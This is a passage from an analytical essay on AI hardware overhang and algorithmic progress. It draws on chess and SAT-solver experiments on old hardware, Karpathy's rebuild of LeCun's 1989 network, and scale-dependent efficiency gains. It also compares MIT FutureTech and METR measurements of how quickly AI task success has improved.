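The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain would take about 100 million MIPS. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach this speed in the 2020s. Consumer graphics cards now reach it, if one counts each calculation as an instruction.

AlexNet fits this account well, because it ran an old method on much faster hardware. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind Gundlach and colleagues' study, adds that most measured efficiency gains of the past decade came from ideas that help more as compute grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* takes this as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic research won't work without limits on compute.

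Speed alone can't explain the timing. ASCI Red was fast enough to train something like AlexNet in the late 1990s, but anyone who tried would also have needed labeled photographs, better training techniques and a reason to commit an expensive machine to neural networks.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker argues that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if other ideas are better. Neural networks were held back for decades by unsuitable hardware, then succeeded by luck when researchers started training them on graphics chips made for gaming. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats, and a year later another team did the same task with only a few graphics chips. The transformer may also owe some of its success to suiting these chips. It processes all the words of a training text at once, which graphics chips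 do well, while an LSTM has to process them in order.

Hooker and Moravec are each partly right. Hooker says that ordinary processors improved about 1,000-fold from 1980 to 2010, which is ten doublings. The switch to graphics cards added a factor of 40, or about five more doublings. Measured in doublings, roughly two thirds of the gain came from the general progress Moravec had in mind, and one third came from using chips that better suited the method.

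Hooker thinks today's specialized chips make the hardware lottery harsher. Capsule networks, for example, were designed to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks, which handle them badly. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built to multiply large tables of numbers. A new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so few people will build one for an unproven idea. Hooker admits that it is hard to tell whether a given idea would have succeeded on other hardware.

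Moravec and Hooker give different reasons why an idea might now be lying unused, and Byrnes's argument about a simple core of intelligence suggests another:

| Explanation | What is missing | Likely surplus of hardware once it arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec | Enough affordable compute | Small, if people keep trying the idea |
| Hooker | A chip that suits the idea | Small if the chip is new, large if people already own it |
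| Byrnes | An insight | Very large |

If an idea is poorly suited to current chips, as Hooker argues some are, today's data centers are of little use to it, however big they are. The hardware-overhang argument therefore depends on a new method running well on chips people already have. Byrnes expects such a method, and expects it to train on something like a gaming card.

### A more efficient method

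Byrnes's figures imply that this method has been possible since about 2017. It would need a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022, and at 4.1-fold growth a year, the largest training runs would have reached that level about five years earlier. The invention lag would then be about nine years so far, which would not be surprising given the history. If compute has kept growing at that rate, the largest runs now use about 300,000 times what the method needs.

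A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* offers a less extreme estimate. Training with as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and may cost $30,000 by 2030. If a brain-like method needs that much computing, few researchers could have afforded to experiment with it until recently. We could then infer little from its absence so far, and the surplus would be much smaller.

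*Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern, suggests that the brain may be like a far larger network that learns in very big, unstable steps. Such a network might need little data and computing to train but perform poorly until near the end of training. If so, researchers could have come across the right method and given up too early, as many did with plain deep networks before 2010.

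Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagrees with Byrnes and argues that weaker and less efficient versions should come first. He thinks somebody should be able to automate much of AI research with a similar method on a large cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine early versions with language models, which would smooth the transition further. Greenblatt adds that language models also have a fairly simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet they took many years of research.

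Greenblatt also uses Go to estimate how much more compute a system needs after it reaches human level. Going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would probably take 30 to 300 times more, or about two and a half to four years of progress at 4.1-fold annual growth. But a developer whose first version runs on one card could rent 300 cards. The delay is therefore long only if the first version already needs a very large cluster, and the two disagree mainly on this point.

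Another commenter argued that each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful by itself, because evolution works in small steps. Someone replied that engineers who copy a modern steam engine piece by piece may get nothing that works until they add the last piece. Byrnes expects something similar of a brain-like system. Unlike language models, it would not start by imitating human text, so it would have to work its way up to human level and could then pass it with little extra research.

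Several newer network designs match the transformer without clearly beating it. One critic concludes that most of the remaining gains come from scale. But these designs all learn from similar data in similar ways, so their results are weak evidence about a method that learns differently.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018, excluding the transformer and one correction to how people scaled it. If this means researchers quickly approach the limit of a new method, a brain-like method might not need years of refinement either, though Byrnes doesn't consider this strong evidence. The ImageNet contest suggests slower refinement, since errors kept falling for five years after AlexNet as teams found better designs and used more compute.

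In 2025 Byrnes expected language models to remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools. If they can do more of the research than that, they may help find a much more efficient method, provided one exists.

The history of neural networks fits Greenblatt's expectation better than Byrnes's. LeCun's digit reader worked 23 years before AlexNet, and deep networks had done well on digits, traffic signs and speech by 2011. But most computer-vision researchers ignored these successes. A method can therefore produce useful early versions and still surprise researchers in its own field.

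## Experiments with new software on old computers

Neural networks improved while processors, datasets and training methods were also improving, so their history alone can't show how much each contributed. A more direct test is to run a new program on an old computer, or an old program on a new one. If the new program does well on the old computer, the hardware was good enough before anyone had developed the idea.

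AI Impacts' *Research topic*, a list of studies that could help forecast AI, proposes two experiments. In one, an AI researcher would take a problem that people worked on in the 1980s and solve it again with modern knowledge but 1980s hardware, ideally with about as much effort as the original researchers spent. In the other, someone would use modern hardware with only a 1970s or 1980s understanding of neural networks. Experts can't easily forget what they know, so AI Impacts suggests using students who haven't yet learned the later ideas. It guessed that each study would take roughly 2,000 hours. It would take less work to look for existing cases, such as very small modern chess programs that use no more hardware than old ones did.

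### Kasparov's level on a 1990s desktop

Chess suits this kind of test because Elo ratings measure playing strength on a single scale. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 100-point lead therefore gives an expected score of about 64%, and a 400-point lead about 91%.

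In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue used 30 processors and 480 special chess chips to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how much computing power a modern program would have needed to do the same. Hippke imitated slower machines by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, could examine. Stockfish then played thousands of games against slower versions of itself and against older programs.

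When Stockfish was limited to 68 million instructions per second, its rating fell to about 2,850, the same as Kasparov's. A 486 desktop processor from 1994 could run about 70 million. The gap between Stockfish and the programs of the time was at most slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

Hippke repeated the work a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using Stockfish speeds recorded on real old processors. This moved the estimate of when Stockfish could have matched Kasparov on a PC from 1994 to 1997. The PC programs of the time did not reach that level until about 2006, so the gap is still roughly ten years.

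The second test also shows how Stockfish's rating falls as its compute shrinks. Each row here has one sixteenth of the compute of the row above:

| Positions examined per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 |
| --- | --- |
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

The first cut removes 97 points and the last removes 899. This is why the gap narrows on the slowest machines, such as the 386 computers of the 1980s. A program needs a certain amount of calculation before clever methods can help it much.

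These dates are approximate. Hippke's estimates of computing speed by year could be off by a factor of a few before 2000. The ratings of programs come mostly from games against other programs, so a rating of 2,850 may not represent quite the same strength for Stockfish as for Kasparov. On the other hand, nobody had adapted Stockfish to old processors, and doing so might have made it faster. In the first test, a chess program based on a neural network needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000.

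### Old software on new computers

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes the reverse test, in which Hippke matched Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against a current version of Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the test showed that it was weaker but not by how much.

The 2013 and 2021 versions of the chess program Stockfish were close enough to compare, and the older one needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one. Over those eight years, a good desktop processor became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Giving the old version eight times the compute closed between 30% and 50% of the rating gap, depending on the rating list, so better software accounts for the other 50% to 70%. Hippke tested only fast games of about 30 seconds, and the split could differ in longer ones.

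Paul Christiano had prompted these tests with a question and a prize of up to $10,000. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) points out that new software can be better because it does the old job with less compute or because it makes better use of a big computer than the old software could. Christiano proposed two matches to separate these effects, one at the strength the old program reaches on old hardware and one at the strength the new program reaches on new hardware.

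Suppose the new program can beat the old one with 1% of the old machine's compute, but the old program would need 10,000 times the new machine's compute to compete with the new program on that machine. The new ideas then save a factor of 100 on the job the old program was built for. The other factor of 100 comes from adapting the software to bigger machines. Only the first factor is a surplus that people could have used at the time.

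Hippke's 32-fold figure comes from a match at the newer program's level, so it includes both kinds of improvement. The part that would have helped in 2013 could be much smaller.

### A ten-year gap without a jump

Chess ratings show no sudden leap when programmers found the right methods, though one might expect one if desktop computers could have played at Kasparov's level about ten years before they did. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the best program on a Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018 and finds no jump of more than ten years' progress. The most notable jump, equal to four years' progress, came in 2008, when the list's organizers added a strong new program and faster test computers at about the same time.

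Both findings are possible because programmers used up the surplus a little at a time. A 32-fold reduction in the compute needed could come from 100 improvements of about 3.4% each. If compute doubles every two years, each improvement equals about five weeks of hardware progress, too little to notice on a graph of yearly ratings. A jump would happen only if people found most of the improvements at once, or if the improvements were useless until the last one was in place.

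One reader of Hippke's first test remarked that the idea of algorithmic progress implies a hardware overhang. Whenever software improves, older machines could, in hindsight, have done more. A large overhang in this retrospective sense is therefore normal and is weak evidence for a future jump. For predicting a jump, the size of the largest single improvement matters more than the total.

### Logic problems on a 1999 computer

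Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, applied both halves of AI Impacts' design to satisfiability (SAT) solvers. A SAT solver looks for a way to set each variable to true or false so that every logical condition in a long list holds. Engineers use these programs for tasks like checking chip designs.

The researchers chose three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. They ran them on a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019, using 200 problems with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. The old computer ran a modern operating system, and each solver could use only 512 megabytes of memory, even on the new computer.

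| Solvers | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp, zChaff and siege (1996–2003) | 73, 48 and 37 | 76, 71 and 93 |
| Glucose, CaDiCaL and MapleSat (2016–2019) | 106, 98 and 77 | 188, 190 and 195 |

New solvers on the old computer averaged 94 problems, and old solvers on the new computer averaged 80. Both combinations reached 124 when counting every problem that at least one of the three solvers could do. Twenty years of software improvements therefore helped about as much as twenty years of hardware improvements.

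Old solvers on the old computer solved an average of 53 problems. New hardware alone added 27 and new software alone added 41, but the two together added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. The exact numbers depend on which problems the researchers picked, but they fit Christiano's suspicion that new software succeeds partly because it suits new machines. MapleSat, which won the 2019 competition, solved the most problems on the new computer but the fewest of the three modern solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its makers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware.

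One idea in this field made more difference than two decades of faster computers. In the 1990s, solvers such as Grasp (1996) began to record why an attempt failed so that they wouldn't repeat the mistake. Satz, a 1998 solver that didn't do this, solved only 7 problems on the old computer and 9 on the new one.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote versions of both methods in the same style, which makes the comparison fairer. On the 1999 computer, the older method solved 6 problems and the newer one solved 31. On the 2019 computer, they solved 4 and 98, although simplifying the problems beforehand raised the older method's total to 45. Learning from failure was a big improvement on the old computer and became more useful on the new one.

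### A 1989 neural network with modern methods

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt Yann LeCun's 1989 digit-reading network and tried to improve it with what researchers had learned since. A laptop trained the rebuilt network in about 90 seconds, while the original took three days on a workstation. The original images had been lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from the larger MNIST collection to match their size.

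| Version | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
| --- | --- |
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 82 |
| Seven times as many training images | 54 |
| Modern methods | 32 |
| Modern methods and more images | 24 |

The modern methods cut mistakes by about 60%, from 82 to 32, without making the network larger. Newer ways to score errors and adjust the weights reduced the count to 72. Shifting the training images by a pixel, to give the network more variety, reduced it to 43. Karpathy then reduced it to 32 by randomly switching off some units during training and using the simpler units that later networks rely on.

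These changes would have quadrupled the training time on LeCun's workstation, from three days to about 12. That was feasible, so there was a real surplus of hardware for reading digits in 1989. Karpathy checked every change against the same test digits, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is.

Karpathy soon used up this surplus, however, and found that many later inventions help only in much larger networks. A transformer of about the same size could not match the 1989 design. He concluded that a time traveler to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

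### Savings that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They took a small transformer and reversed its modern refinements one at a time. Most had cut the compute needed by less than half. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design, together cut compute by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7. Improvements often overlap, so combining the gains that individual papers report can greatly exaggerate progress.

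They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million weights, to see how quickly each improved with compute. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Part of the loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, and the rest falls according to

avoidable loss = *A* × compute^(−*α*)

where *A* is a constant for each design. The exponent *α* was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for an early transformer. The transformer's loss therefore falls faster, and its advantage grows roughly as compute to the power

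0.089 / 0.067 − 1 ≈ 0.33

Each tenfold increase in compute about doubles the advantage.

The other large gain came from a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. The old and new rules work about equally well for small models, but the new rule works better for large ones. When the results are extrapolated to typical training runs of 2023, the transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, the correction by another factor of 3.7, and all the other changes together by only 2.6. The combined reduction is about 3,360-fold, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms.

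*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this 2.6-fold saving over 11 years with older estimates. One found that the compute needed for a given level of language performance halved every 8.4 months, and another found a nine-month halving time for image recognition. The 2.6-fold saving amounts to one halving about every eight years.

Gundlach and colleagues' total depends heavily on extrapolation. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the figure of 3,360 could be anything from 485 to 35,860. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI objects that the experiments stop at around 10¹⁸ calculations, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. A well-tuned LSTM might also do better, since few people have studied how best to enlarge one. But the broad pattern also appears in two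 other studies cited by Forethought, in which the savings from "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word, grow with compute.

### What old hardware could have done with a transformer

These measurements change what it means to say that old hardware could have run today's ideas. Applying the same formula to older machines gives a rough picture:

| Training compute, in calculations | Equivalent | Compute saved by an early transformer |
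| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 10¹² | LeCun's 1989 workstation for about five months | None |
| 10¹⁸ | The fastest supercomputer of 1997 for 12 days | About 60-fold |
| 1.3 × 10²² | A typical notable model of 2023 | About 1,300-fold |

The first row lies far below the range of the experiments, though Karpathy's failure with a tiny transformer is consistent with it. The last row includes the 2022 correction. A transformer would have run on the 1989 workstation, but nobody would have had a reason to prefer it. On the 1997 supercomputer it would have been a major advance, if anyone had given it 12 days of computing time.

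An idea's dependence on scale also affects when people discover it. A researcher with a small computer may test a good method, see little benefit and drop it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might even do harm at small scale but help at large scale. Forethought argues that more compute makes such ideas easier to find, because even a badly built transformer in 2026 would clearly beat an LSTM. If so, a surplus of compute tends to shorten the invention lag that created it, as long as somebody tries the idea on a large machine.

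*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that when progress depends on scale, a new method can raise capabilities more for a lab with a large compute budget than for one with a small one. An idea that arrives late, when compute is plentiful, could therefore cause a larger initial jump in capabilities.

If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, it would have arrived with a 352-fold saving in compute instead of the 77-fold saving it had in 2017. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, that is 4.2 years of progress instead of 3.1, so a six-year delay would have made the jump only about one year bigger. The difference might have been even smaller, because companies might not have bought as much compute to train LSTMs.

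On the other hand, compute can limit what new ideas achieve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. Even a large improvement in algorithms would then have a limited effect until people built more hardware. In this model, surplus compute helps produce a jump only if the new algorithm happens to suit the amount of compute that already exists.

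### Progress in small models

Other studies find considerable progress at small scale, much of it from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, came close to AI Impacts' design by combining public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of training text from the same years. They trained each model with up to 10¹⁹ calculations and tested the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

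Better model designs cut the compute needed 3.7-fold, and better data cut it 12-fold. Patel and Han's yearly rate for both together implies a saving of about 15-fold over six years, again well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the two would give. Somebody in 2019 could therefore have done much more with the same computer if the 2025 data had existed. Patel and Han think careful selection of data may matter less for large models, which can learn from almost anything. If they are right, the saving from better data shrinks as models get larger, while the saving from the transformer grows.

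The cost of training a small language model has also fallen dramatically. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Karpathy's nanochat matches its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a rough division of the 600:

| Source of the reduction | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Better data | 8 |
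| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Code that uses the hardware more fully | 2.5 |

Byrnes presents these factors as a plausible guess. If they are about right, a laboratory in 2019 with today's methods and data could have trained GPT-2 for a few hundred dollars.

At the frontier, compute has mattered far more than algorithmic advances. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed 809 language models released from late 2022 to early 2025. Algorithmic advances shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.5, while the compute used to train the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold. Compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Yet by the end of the period, the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a modest score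 needed only one-fiftieth as much compute as at the start.

That 50-fold fall is compatible with the slow small-scale progress that Gundlach and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues changed the design and kept the training text fixed. Mertens and colleagues compared finished models, whose makers had also improved the data and the later stages of training. Some small models also learn from the output of larger ones, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute that went into the larger model.

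### What people at the time could have found

Distillation is one of several ways new software gives old computers the benefits of modern ones. Another is large-scale testing, as with Stockfish, whose developers test a change by having the program play thousands of fast games. Programmers in 1994 could not have done this on the same scale. Christiano wanted to leave out, or at least measure separately, any chess knowledge that took more compute to produce than the old program's makers had available. Hippke played without libraries of openings and endgames in the later tests, but nobody can remove the effects of years of computer testing from the program itself.

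Karpathy also knew which methods would work. The five or so changes that improved the 1989 network came from 33 years of research, which also produced many ideas that failed. Finding the same changes in 1989 would have taken far more computer time than the 12 days needed to use them. So these experiments measure how much an old computer could have done with the finished method, which is more than its owners could have achieved by themselves.

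This matters less for a future breakthrough in AI, because whoever makes it will have modern computers both to find it and to run it. The choice of tasks matters more. A commenter on Christiano's question objected that researchers pick chess for its long, consistent record, and that such records come from fields where progress was slow and made up of many small tricks. The commenter said that in other fields a single paper has cut the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude.

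The board game go is a reason to doubt that chess is typical. According to another commenter, the neural-network program KataGo plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no search, while older go programs could not reach that level even on large clusters. But the same commenter doubted that anyone could train such a network on ordinary processors, let alone on 20-year-old ones. Old computers may have had more than enough power to run a good go program but far too little to create one. The commenter therefore thought that Christiano's experiment would reveal little about the future of AI unless it dealt with neural networks. Christiano replied that similar returns to research in several fields would still be some evidence about neural networks.

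## How evenly AI has improved since 2020

Experiments on old computers show what earlier machines could have done with today's methods, but not whether AI improved in jumps as companies released new models. Two large sets of measurements seem to conflict on this. Researchers at MIT FutureTech found a broad, gradual rise across thousands of ordinary work tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests them mainly on software tasks, and its data suggest that success on a given task can go from rare to usual within a few years.

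### Thousands of ordinary work tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two ways AI could become able to do people's work. In a crashing wave, models go quickly from nearly always failing at a narrow group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, success rates rise modestly on almost all tasks at once.

The researchers distinguish sudden jumps from gradual improvement by how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If success drops from 95% to 5% over a narrow range of lengths, a slightly better model moves the drop toward longer tasks, and tasks between the old and new drops suddenly become possible. If success declines slowly with length, the same improvement adds a few percentage points to the success rate on short and long tasks alike.

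The tasks came from O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. The researchers kept the tasks on which they estimated a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and used another model to write realistic examples. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered in up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant a manager could accept the answer without edits. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

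Overall, 60% of the answers were usable without edits. About 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates fell only slowly as tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in task length lowered a 60% success rate by 6.6 percentage points.

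The statistical model behind these figures is

log-odds of success = *a* + *d* × release date − *b* × log₁₀(task length)

where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The slope *b* was 0.27 for the best models of 2023 and 2024 and 0.28 for those of 2025, so newer models improved about equally on short and long tasks. Larger models, by contrast, had their biggest advantage over smaller ones on short tasks.

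Mertens and colleagues also report that the length of tasks models can complete at a fixed success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This sounds faster than it is, because success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, so an improvement of about two percentage points is enough to double the length. They therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself.

### METR's time horizon

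METR estimates how long a task can be before an AI model fails half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first times human experts on the tasks, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Most of the tasks involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity, and software can check the results.

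METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons.

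Success falls much faster with length in METR's data. Mertens and colleagues reanalyzed those data and got a slope of 1.08, four times their own. Putting both slopes into their formula shows what this means for one particular task:

| | MIT study | METR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who or what judges success | Experienced workers | Mostly automatic tests |
| Slope *b* | 0.27 | 1.08 |
| Success on a task ten times as long, starting from 60% | 53% | 34% |
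| Years for success on one task to rise from 10% to 90% | About 12 | About 4.5 |

The last row assumes that METR's horizon doubles every four months, its more recent pace. That row fits MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), which describes METR's work as showing that models go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years.

### Why the two studies differ

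Leaving out METR's shortest tasks, some of which take people only seconds, lowers the slope only from 1.08 to 0.99. Workers' estimates of how long a task takes are unreliable, which makes a slope look flatter, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

Mertens and colleagues think the type of task matters more. In their model, completing a task requires a number of consecutive steps without a fatal error, and this number grows as a power of the task's length. The slope is steep when longer tasks contain many more steps that depend on each other, which is true of finding a subtle bug but may not be true of much office work.

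However, the subject alone can't be the reason, because computer and mathematical occupations have a slope of only 0.29 in the MIT study. The form of the test may matter more. Each MIT example gave the model everything it needed in about 150 words and asked for a short text. A person might need days for the real job, but the model never had to open files, run a program or deal with its own earlier mistakes. Raters may also overlook errors that an automatic test would catch, and random rating mistakes would flatten the slope too.

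Figures from OpenAI's own research staff point the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish the work that researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), they did so without human help like this:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
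| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October figures imply a slope of about 1.5, much closer to METR's than to the MIT study's. The agents were doing real work, so the steep decline isn't just a peculiarity of METR's tests. Their log-odds of success also rose five to six times as fast as in the MIT study. But OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed the work they gave the agents, and two bands are very little data for estimating a slope.

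Most plausibly, AI improves evenly at written answers that a person can judge quickly, and more abruptly at long tasks where one mistake spoils the rest. An overhang would be most worrying in long tasks, so the MIT result is only partly reassuring.

### Whether progress has sped up

METR's time horizon has been growing faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put its doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The doubling time was about four months by 2026.

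The biggest recent step on this measure was still small by AI Impacts' standard. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the horizon rose from about 5 hours with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. At one doubling every four months, that increase would normally take five months, so the discontinuity is two and a half months. The estimate for Opus 4.6 ranges from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even 66 hours would make the discontinuity only about a year. At the same doubling rate, a model would need a horizon about a billion times as long as its predecessor's to pass the ten-year mark.

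The exact horizons are uncertain. When METR added longer tasks in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable (METR, 2026). The growth rate also depended somewhat on which tasks METR included. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

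Lengthening tasks by the same factor may also not make them harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had passed 30 minutes by 2025, which makes the fast growth since then more impressive.

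METR has responded by adding harder tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports continued exponential growth in some abilities but weaker results on tasks that need judgment. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In a predeployment evaluation, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

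Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that scores have risen faster since late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is above even this faster trend and beats the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is only one data point. The five-point lead is also not much larger than the revisions to the index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had earlier given Astra's score as 166, three points lower.

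The strongest sign of a recent speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR examined Anthropic's internal models and records. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main result was that progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing AI research, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

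Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Progress depends on both compute and algorithms, so if only algorithms sped up, they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, the work would have to go four to nine times as fast. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra roughly guesses that it would have to go ten times as fast.

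AI Impacts had asked for a quantitative reason to think a feedback loop in AI would differ from those in other technologies. METR's assessment begins to provide one, though it covers only one company for one year. Two years of progress in one year is a discontinuity of only one year. But change could become very fast if the pace keeps doubling.

Some measures of everyday usefulness look much less dramatic. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with data from inside OpenAI. At 80% reliability, the estimated time horizon was 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data. Ratios like this can make the gap sound worse than it is, because the success rate changes much less than task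 length does. With METR's slope, a 33-fold gap means that a model expected to succeed 80% of the time actually succeeds about 44% of the time, which is still a large shortfall.

### How scoring can create a jump

Steady improvement can look sudden if a test gives credit only for a perfect result. Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and that any mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then

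*p*^*n*

If the model's error rate on a single step halves every year, its success changes like this:

| Year | One step | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 4 | 98.75% | 88% | 53% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 94% | 73% |

Somebody who tested only the fifty-step task would see almost total failure in the first year and success most of the time by the fifth, even though the success rate on single steps would have risen by less than ten percentage points.

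The same formula can produce METR's exponential trend. Success reaches 50% when *n* is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can do. A horizon that doubles every four months could therefore result simply from the error rate halving every four months.

However, real tasks don't follow the formula closely. If a model succeeds 60% of the time on one task, the formula predicts 0.6% on a task with ten times as many steps, while METR's slope gives 34% on a task that is ten times as long. Models can notice and fix some mistakes, and longer tasks don't always have proportionally more steps. Success also depends on the task, not just on luck. On tasks close to its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

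AI researchers debated such sudden jumps several years ago, calling them emergent abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that were absent in small language models and seemed to appear without warning in larger ones. A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. In arithmetic, for instance, scores jumped when only a fully correct answer counted, but improved steadily when nearly correct answers earned credit.

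The reply explains many jumps, but they still matter, because people who need a correct sum or a working program get little from one that is nearly right. The reply also means that a forecaster can often predict such a jump by measuring the separate steps.

Scores on single tests can still jump enormously. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in an unfamiliar game without instructions and leaves it to work out the rules. According to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, scores rose from 0.51% to 99.9% in about half a year. Yet on Epoch AI's broad index, Astra was at first only two points ahead of the next-best model. AI Impacts' survey of older technologies also found jumps on narrow measures that hardly showed up on broad ones.

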